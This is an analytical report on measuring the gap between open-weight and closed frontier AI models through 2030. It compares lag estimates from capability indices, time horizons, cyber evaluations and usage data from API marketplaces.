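# Forecasting the open-weight share of frontier AI capability through 2030

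## What an open-weight share of frontier capability means

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model's trained parameters and run the model on their own or rented computers. Closed models stay on the servers of their developer or a partner, and outsiders can use them only as a service. In 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by between two and ten months, depending on who measures and how. The size of this gap, and how it changes through 2030, matters for policy because developers can refuse customers, watch for misuse or withdraw a model when it is closed, but can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. Rules that work through developers therefore lose part of their effect once anyone can download a model with similar capabilities.

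### Weights, open weights and open source

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that passes an input through them. Training adjusts the weights using enormous amounts of text and many practice problems, and it accounts for most of the cost of making a model. Whoever obtains the weights gets the result of that training without paying for it. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data to change its behaviour. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can remove a model's built-in refusals this way at little cost, and may even weaken these safeguards by accident.

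"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though people often use them as synonyms. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires the parameters, the training code and detailed information about the training data, all under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. Developers may withhold data they cannot legally share, provided they describe it. Volunteers who tested existing systems against the definition found that Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit groups, met it, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. According to The Decoder, Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models but keeps the training data private and restricts what users may do.

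The spread of capability depends on the weights. Anyone who has them can run and alter a model, though not rebuild it from scratch without the data and code. The research organisation Epoch AI sorts downloadable models by licence into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial. All three count as open-weight here, because a licence does little to prevent prohibited uses once the weights have been released. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

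### The frontier, and who has come near it

The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly usable model has reached by a given date. This definition excludes unreleased models, and Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The open-weight share of frontier capability is therefore likely to be higher under this definition than under one that includes unreleased models.

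Meta made downloadable models prominent in 2023 with its Llama series, though they were then well behind the frontier. On Epoch AI's capability index, the largest Llama 2 model, released that July, scores 113, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released four months earlier, scores 126. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. R1 rivalled OpenAI's closed o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

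Chinese developers have led since. In November 2026, all twelve models listed in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* were Chinese, with Kimi K3.1 Pro from the start-up Moonshot AI in first place. But in the firm's broader ranking, *开放权重模型比较*, a model from the US company Thinking Machines is just behind the top three.

### Four things "share" can mean

Statements about how much of the frontier is open use at least four different measures, and they answer different questions.

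| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Lag, in months | How long after a closed model reaches a level does an open-weight model reach it? |
| Index gap, in points | How far apart are the best closed and the best open-weight model on one date? |
| Fraction of levels or tasks reached | How much of what the frontier can do can a downloadable model do as well? |
| Usage share | How much of the actual use of AI goes to open-weight models? |

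Epoch AI calculated the first two measures for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score must exceed the closed model's. The index gap, which is the difference in scores, averaged 8 points.

Different indices use different units, so an 8-point gap on Epoch's index cannot be compared with the 6-point gap that Artificial Analysis reported on its own index for April 2026 in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

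The open-weight share could also be measured by counting the tests on which an open model beats a closed one, but the result depends on which closed model is used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) tallied the results on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published for its Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, or about a third. The developer also chose the tests, and the count gives narrow and wide losses the same weight.

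Usage share does not measure capability, because people choose models for price, privacy and habit. A small model that runs on a laptop may get more downloads than a far stronger one. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, the largest of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, was about 400 times the size of the smallest.

### Why one index score cannot be divided by another

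Because of how the index works, the ratio of two scores can't be read as a percentage of frontier capability. If the best open-weight model scores 152 and the best closed model scores 159, the open-weight model is not at 96 percent of the frontier.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number, which Epoch AI derives from 41 benchmarks. Single benchmarks are a poor yardstick over several years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. The index links them through the models that took more than one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They suppose that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

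score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers then fitted these values to 1,324 known scores of 179 models.

The equation uses only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score unchanged. Multiplying them all by the same positive number also changes nothing if the steepness is divided by that number. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero or unit, and both have to be chosen. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark. For its public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at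 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ratios of ECI scores depend on the choice of scale. In the paper's units, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which would put GPT-4 at 60 percent of GPT-5. On the public index, they score about 126 and 150, which would put it at 84 percent. Neither percentage measures the models' relative capability. Similarly, a 20°C day is not twice as warm as a 10°C day, though it is 10 degrees warmer. Differences in ECI scores can be compared, so a gap of 8 points is twice a gap of 4.

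### What a time horizon measures

A share is a ratio, so it needs a scale with a natural zero. The best-known candidate is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed paid professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ran AI models on the same tasks, about eight times each, and fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 percent. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025.

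Hours have a true zero, so one model's horizon can meaningfully be half of another's. Some distortions also don't affect this ratio. If the professionals were all slower than the best engineers by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the ratio between two models would stay the same.

ECI scores can be roughly converted into time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. By their conversion, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiplies the horizon by about 48, so GPT-4 has about 2 percent of GPT-5's horizon, far below 60 or 84 percent.

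The ratio does not measure a share of work. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, since some tasks are worth handing over only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, and the remaining failures may take more human labour to repair. The horizon is also not the time a model can work alone, because models usually finish a task much faster than people do. Horizons vary greatly by field, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The forum post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fairly describes the index as general but abstract and the horizon as concrete but narrow.

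### The penetration fraction

With a scale that permits ratios, the penetration fraction can be defined exactly as the horizon of the best open-weight model divided by the horizon of the best closed model on the same date. But the individual measurements are too imprecise to give a reliable ratio. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that reasonable alternative curves lower the figures for recent models by up to 35 percent. Open-weight models are also scarce in the data. The update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which runs to May 2026, lists none after Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025.

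Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together. So it is better to calculate the fraction from two quantities that describe trends, the lag L and the frontier's doubling time D, both in months. The derivation below is an illustration, not a published estimate.

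Suppose the frontier horizon doubles every D months. If it is H now, then L months ago it was H × 2^(−L/D). An open-weight model with a lag of L months has today the horizon that the frontier had then. Dividing its horizon by H leaves

p = 2^(−L/D)

If the lag and the doubling time are both four months, the exponent is −1 and p is 50 percent, so the best downloadable model can complete tasks half as long as the best closed model can. Four months is Epoch's average lag for early 2026 and is close to the doubling time that Ho and colleagues derive from their index.

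The fraction p stays constant as long as both the lag and the doubling time do. If open-weight developers stay four months behind and the doubling time stays at four months, p remains at 50 percent. If the frontier speeds up, p falls even when the lag is unchanged. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revised figures of January 2026, estimates that time horizons grew by a factor of about 3 a year before 2024 and about 10 a year since. With a four-month lag, p is 69 percent at the slower rate and 46 percent at the faster one.

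The formula is less reliable when its two inputs, the lag and the doubling time, measure different capabilities. Epoch AI's four-month lag comes from a general index, while METR's doubling times come mostly from software tasks. The lag also varies by field, and Epoch AI estimates it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

The index gap provides a separate check on p. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The 8-point gap of early 2026 would then be 1.6 doublings, making p about 33 percent instead of the 50 percent given by the four-month lag. Most of this difference comes from the lenient rule behind that lag, which counts an open-weight model as level if it is not clearly worse. The stricter six-month lag gives 35 percent. Anyone who quotes a penetration fraction should therefore say which lag they used.

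### Relative share and fixed thresholds

The penetration fraction is a relative share that measures how close open-weight models are to a moving frontier. Whether anyone can download a given capability, such as the ability to find and exploit a certain class of software flaw, is a separate question with a fixed threshold.

The open-weight share and the absolute capability of open models can move in opposite directions. With a constant lag, the share is 69 percent if the frontier horizon grows threefold a year and 46 percent if it grows tenfold. But the horizon of the best downloadable model grows at the same rate as the frontier, so open models reach dangerous thresholds sooner in the tenfold case, even though their share is smaller. If open-weight releases stopped altogether, the share would fall towards zero, but every capability already released would remain available.

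Nobody can recall released weights, so once an open-weight model reaches a fixed capability threshold, that level of capability stays available. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because people can copy the files and pass them on indefinitely, whatever the developer later decides. When GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, no downloadable model had reached its level. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133 on Epoch's index against GPT-4's 126, so from then on at the latest, anyone with the hardware could run a model with that level of general capability. The frontier had reached 143 with o1 that same month, but this did not make GPT-4's level any less available.

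Competition between companies depends mainly on the relative share, since customers compare the models available at the time. Misuse depends more on capability thresholds, since someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs only a model good enough for the job. For such a capability, the lag is also the adaptation window, the time between when it appears in closed models and when it becomes downloadable, during which hospitals, software makers and governments can prepare their defences.

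## How far behind open-weight models are

DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro in April 2026. In DeepSeek's published test results, the model was about two months behind the best closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and estimated the gap at about eight months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks.

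The evaluators agree on when V4 Pro came out, but they gave it different tests and used different rules for converting its score into an earlier date. Either choice can change the estimated lag by several months.

### Epoch AI's index

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the ECI scores of the best model of any kind and the best open-weight model over time. The lag is how long open-weight models take to match the best model's score, and the index gap is the difference between the two scores on a given date. From January 2023 to October 2025, the lag averaged 3.5 months (90 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), and the gap averaged 7 points (0 to 14).

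Epoch treats DeepSeek-V2, released about 14 months after GPT-4, as equal to it because the difference between their scores (125 and 126) is not statistically significant. Epoch also thought the gap in late 2025 was smaller than the chart showed, because newer open models such as gpt-oss-120b did not yet have enough test results to receive a score.

Epoch AI's day-by-day estimate of four months, which ran to 28 May 2026, counts an open model as level with an earlier leader if it beats that leader in at least 5 percent of many recalculations of the index. Each recalculation uses a random sample, drawn with repeats, from Epoch's collection of benchmark scores. Because a model can pass while losing 95 percent of the recalculations, the stricter rule, which requires a higher score outright, adds two months to the estimate. The 8-point gap, with an interval from 7 to 11, does not depend on the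 rule.

The two estimates also measure the lag from different dates. The 2025 estimate counts DeepSeek-V2's 14 months from GPT-4's release. The 2026 estimate counts from the last day when the leading closed model was not significantly better than the open one. This newer rule leaves out the months that a closed model can spend in the lead before another overtakes it.

The measured lag can differ by months depending on the starting date. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0 on the index, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, scores 153.5. An open model released in late April 2026 that exactly matched GPT-5's score would be more than eight months behind if we count from GPT-5's release, but about five months behind if we count from the day Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5.

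The daily calculation also has the opposite effect, because the lag grows each day until a better open model appears. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Taking the scores at face value, it was at least five months behind on its first day. If no better open model had come out by 28 May, it would have been more than six months behind.

Epoch describes the early 2026 gap as slightly larger than the earlier one. But the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the two procedures differ, the newer one covers only five months, and four months is well within the earlier confidence interval.

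### Why eight points are not eight months

The index gap and the lag both describe the distance between open and closed models, but converting the gap into months can give a lag about twice as long as the one Epoch measured. Epoch notes that 8 points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. That is a gain of about one point a month, so an 8-point gap would be a lag of about eight months.

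Part of the mismatch comes from the lenient rule, which applies only to the lag. The strict rule gives a six-month lag, which is closer to what the trend rate implies.

The rest comes largely from the uneven pace of the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored no higher in November 2025 than GPT-5 had in August. Then, in just over five months, releases from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro raised the leading score from about 150 to 159. During that period, an 8-point gain took between four and five months. The leading score rises by different amounts at irregular intervals, which converting points to months at the average rate ignores.

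The October 2025 figures have a further problem, because Epoch averaged the lag in months over score levels but the gap in points over dates. A long period without a new leader adds many dates to the points average but no new levels to the months average. It is therefore better to use a measured lag than to divide the gap in points by the index's yearly growth.

### A clock for every score level

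An analyst can measure the lag separately for each benchmark and score level instead of combining benchmarks into one index. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* does this for WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. For each accuracy level, the paper measures the time between the first closed model to pass it and the first open model to do so.

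A larger count from May 2026 applied the method to 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private (meaning their questions are not openly available). For most benchmarks, the levels were 5 percentage points apart. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, came out on 12 September 2024 and passed several levels at once. DeepSeek-R1 passed some of the same levels on 20 January 2025, so the lag at those levels was 4.3 months. When the same two models set the lag at several levels of one benchmark, they counted only once. That left about 110 data points.

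As of May 2026, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. On both sets, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when R1 appeared, and has grown since. This trend is more credible because the two sets have no benchmark in common. Counting only Chinese open models gives nearly the same result from July 2024 onward.

A lag can be dated from when the closed model came out or from when an open model matched it. R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. The forward-looking lag assigns those months to September 2024, as the time o1-preview's level would remain closed. The backward-looking lag assigns them to January 2025, as how far behind the best open model had been. Policymakers mostly want the forward-looking figure, which would show when today's best closed capabilities will become downloadable. But nobody knows that figure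 until an open model catches up. Averaging only the completed lags for recent closed models would understate the lag, because it would leave out the levels that open developers are slow to reach. The May 2026 count therefore uses the backward-looking lag, which allows a fair comparison between now and earlier years.

Even with this choice, the figure still differs from Epoch's. A strong open model that appears after a pause may close old gaps along with recent ones. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, Kimi K2.5 closed a gap about ten months old, although the model was less than ten months behind the frontier. Some of the difference between Epoch's four months and the 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks therefore comes from how the lag is counted.

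The data also have weaknesses. Few benchmarks include every important model, so each data point requires a judgement about whether a missing model would have reached the same level first. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made these judgements, and people overruled it in several cases, always to include more data. Developers reported many of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves. On GSM8K, an old set of school mathematics problems, about 70 percent of scores come from developers' technical reports, with differing numbers of worked examples in the prompt. Several private benchmarks are not fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and testing has exposed some ARC-AGI puzzles to closed models. If this helped the closed models, they reached each level too early, and the lag measured on private benchmarks is too long.

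### Tuning to the test

The usual explanation for the difference between public and private benchmarks is that open developers prepare more for the public ones. Test questions can end up in the training data (contamination), and developers can tune a model to score higher on well-known tests without making it much better at anything else. Closed developers can do the same, so the measured lag shrinks only if open developers do it more. Epoch suspects that they do, and gives this as a reason its own four-month estimate may be too low.

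CAISI's test of V4 Pro is useful because the agency committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. Two were private or nearly private: PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
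| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

On the first three benchmarks, V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead, as DeepSeek's own results suggest. On PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 it is 16 and 17 points behind. This pattern is consistent with the suspected tuning but doesn't prove it. All three models score near the maximum on the mathematics tests, so a large difference in ability would not show up there. V4 Pro also trails on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which uses public problems. DeepSeek's report did not feature that test, so the gap may depend more on whether the developer was paying attention to a benchmark than on whether the benchmark is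 secret.

CAISI combines the benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from school and psychological testing. The method works like the ECI, but on single questions and without a separate steepness for each test. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five fields. On its scale, V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, and each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times out of ten.

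V4 Pro's results are similar to those of GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier, and CAISI measures the lag from that release. If it measured from the day GPT-5 lost the lead on Epoch's index, the lag would be about five months, so at least part of the disagreement with Epoch comes from the choice of start date. CAISI also compares the best Chinese models with the best American ones, though the leading Chinese model it had tested at the time was also open-weight.

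Two months later, the gap was smaller, at about six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In coding, GLM-5.2 solved only 42 percent of PortBench, clearly less than the older Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

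Poor hosting is unlikely to explain these results. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. It also used Z.ai's preferred prompt for the mathematics tests; GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

### Cyber capabilities

Evaluators have measured the lag more often for hacking than for any other field. AISI uses two kinds of test, the first of which has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

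The second is a simulated company network that the model has to attack without help. In "The Last Ones", an attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best model at hacking. AISI's published range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

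AISI regards the network exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It is also hard to say whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders, and nothing a model does sets off an alarm, so the exercises can be used to rank models but don't show how well those models would do against a guarded target.

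For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag in cyber therefore seems to have narrowed, while the lag on the 17-benchmark count widened. Both can be true, since AISI's figures cover only cyber and the 17 benchmarks cover a mixture of fields. But GLM-5.2 reached the level of February 2026, and in April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open models will match those jumps as quickly.

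Later results suggest that this caution was right. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found Moonshot AI's new model significantly below the latest frontier models. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind. The four-month lag on AISI's short tasks and the 6-to-7-month lag on Epoch's index come from different tests, so they don't establish that the gap has widened again.

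Lyptus Research also measured the lag with time horizons, using 291 hacking tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of about 5.7 months. The horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models can handle attacks about half as long as the best closed ones. These horizons depend heavily on how much computing a model may use. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it generate ten million tokens, or pieces of text, instead of two million.

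Mozilla's fit to METR's time horizons puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind. Kimi K2 Thinking, the last open-weight model on METR's list, was further behind. Its horizon of about an hour was similar to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about nine months earlier.

### A lag that grows by a day every day

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the simplest rule. He measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which has a common scale over time, unlike the firm's better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions.

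Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 337 points. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93. The best closed model at that point, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, almost three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

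Both 64 and 93 days are correct, but a model's lag is smallest on the day it is released, so averaging release-day lags makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are on a typical day. Raschka's release-day lags for several major open releases since 2024 range from roughly two to six months, including 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies nearly the same rule to the Intelligence Index. It gives a lag of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI put eight months behind, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. On this measure, the lag was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude 3 Opus after 9.8 months, and it later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. On the 17-benchmark count, the lag was narrowest just one month after that December peak. V3 answered questions directly, but DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model,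 less than four weeks later. Because there are so few leading open models, a single release can shift the measured lag from its widest to nearly its narrowest.

### Llama 3.1 405B: zero days, 71 days or 16 months

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Raschka puts it 71 days behind. TIME, reporting on a study Epoch published later that year, says the model took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Ben Cottier, who led the study, put the best open models about a year behind in general. In the WeirdML analysis, Llama also took more than a year to match GPT-4, although that analysis counts only from June 2023 because the original GPT-4 could not take in enough text for the test.

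The estimates all count to Llama's release in July 2024 and differ only in which closed model they count from. The sixteen-month estimate starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the 71-day estimate starts from GPT-4o, which it released on 13 May 2024. Llama could match both because it was a large improvement on earlier open models.

Epoch AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, show that one score can give several different estimates of the lag. Llama scored 51 percent.

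| Closed model | Released | GPQA Diamond | Time before Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | June 2023 | 33% | 13 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 43% | 8.5 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 48% | 4.6 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49% | 2.3 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 56% | 1.1 months |

Llama is ahead of the first four, so an analyst could reasonably measure the lag from any of them. Raschka's rule uses the closed model that first reached Llama's score, so it measures the position of the newest open model. Epoch's 2024 figure measures how long open-weight models took to match GPT-4, which also depends on the test. Meta's smaller Llama 3-70B had already passed GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond in April 2024 with 38 percent, and DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 on the ECI in May.

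Epoch's later work leads to a third estimate. Llama is 5 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, but each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could be chance. On the ECI, Llama and GPT-4o both score 128, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. Under the October 2025 rule, a difference that small counts as a tie, so Llama's lag behind the best closed model was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Epoch has therefore published both the longest and the shortest estimates of Llama's lag, and the two are consistent.

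The fixed-level count suits questions about misuse, and Raschka's count suits those about competition. For Llama, the fixed-level count gives a lag about seven times as long as Raschka's.

### The estimates side by side

| Source | Date | Domain | How the lag is counted | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | Average over score levels, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months |
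| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | Average over days, lenient or strict rule | 4 or 6 months |
| 17-benchmark count | May 2026 | Mixed, public tests | Age of the gaps that open models close | 4–6 months |
| 17-benchmark count | May 2026 | Mixed, private tests | Age of the gaps that open models close | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Back to the release of a similar US model | About 8 months |
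| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall, GLM-5.2 | Back to the release of a similar US model | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | Back to the release of a similar closed model | 4–7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | Cyber | Difference in time horizons | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | Open against closed models on one benchmark | About 7 months |
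| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber index | Back to when closed models had the same score | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Back to the first closed model with the same score | 64 days at release, 93 a month later |

Several biases make the lag look longer than it is. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and hosting faults can lower the scores without anyone noticing. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrates them slightly. The first model to pass a given level often does so partly by luck, and closed models get more chances at a lucky result because most benchmarks include more of them. Open models that nobody has tested yet also lengthen the measured lag, because an older, weaker model is used in their place.

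Other biases shorten the measured lag, including tuning to public tests, using tests on which every strong model scores near the maximum, setting generous rules for what counts as catching up, and measuring only on release day. All of these estimates also leave out unreleased closed models. The measured lag may also be too short because benchmarks differ from everyday work. The large closed developers have more business customers and learn from what those customers do, so their lead in practical use could be greater than even private tests show, though this is a guess.

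The sizes of these effects are mostly unknown. Epoch's lenient rule shortens its estimate by two months. The lag in the 17-benchmark count is about four months shorter on public tests than on private ones, and tuning probably accounts for much of that difference. If so, the general lag in the first half of 2026 was closer to six or eight months than to the four Epoch reports, at least for tasks that open developers had not prepared for.

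## How much open-weight models are used, and who can run them

The open-weight share of usage depends even more on the measure than the lag does. In the summer of 2026, open-weight models handled about two thirds of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. In a business spending index for the same summer, about 6 percent of companies that buy AI paid for platforms that offer open models.

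### Tokens and money on OpenRouter

Companies that build AI into their products usually pay by the token. OpenRouter gives them one connection to hundreds of open and closed models and publishes how many tokens each model processes. Few other sources cover both kinds of model, so most claims about the open share of AI use rely on OpenRouter's data.

The often-repeated figure that closed models earn 96 percent of revenue comes from Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They found that open models processed 21 percent of OpenRouter's tokens from May to September 2025 and earned 4 percent of the revenue. They did not see actual payments, so they estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by its lowest listed price. Open models' share of revenue was much smaller than their share of tokens because they cost about a sixth as much as closed models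 on average.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that the open-weight share had reached about a third by late 2025. The share doubled within months, although the paper had described the balance between open and closed models as settled at roughly 30 percent. In June 2026 the investor Tunguz put it at 69 percent of the tokens that could be assigned to a named open or closed model. By July, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models from the four leading US laboratories had 23 percent of the traffic, although their absolute use was still growing. In August, eight of the ten models with the most tokens were open-weight, according to a Mozilla count reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

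Closed models have a larger share of usage when it is measured in requests instead of tokens. In June 2026, Google received 28.7 percent of OpenRouter's requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI together received about 20 percent, according to Business Standard. Open models do more of the work that uses many tokens per request, such as running coding agents that read whole projects.

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of spending on running language models. Its data leave out closed-model use through chatbot subscriptions and direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic, as well as open-model use on private servers. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that he expects OpenRouter's users to favour open models because the site exists to let people swap models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against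 using OpenRouter's data in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, partly because the figures over-represent models that developers cannot easily reach elsewhere.

But OpenRouter also misses a very large amount of open use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or 100 trillion in about two and a half days. No published data show which of the two omissions is larger.

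Mozilla, which advocates open models, applied the OpenRouter figures to the whole market. In announcing its July 2026 report, it wrote that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" and capture 4 percent of the revenue. The usage figure is from late 2025, but the revenue figure is from the preceding summer, when open models' share of tokens was a fifth.

### Another gateway, and counts of firms and developers

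Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a similar gateway for applications in production. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens was 11 percent in April 2026, 29 percent in June and 36 percent in July. The share of spending stayed below 4 percent until June, then rose to 8.6 percent. These figures cover only four Chinese developers that serve their own open models, so the full share is probably higher.

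Two new models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, account for nearly all of the rise in spending. They cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, so open-weight models are not always cheap. If developers keep charging more for the strongest open models, those models' share of revenue could grow quickly even if their share of tokens stays the same. Anthropic still receives 65 percent of spending on the gateway while processing 30 percent of its tokens.

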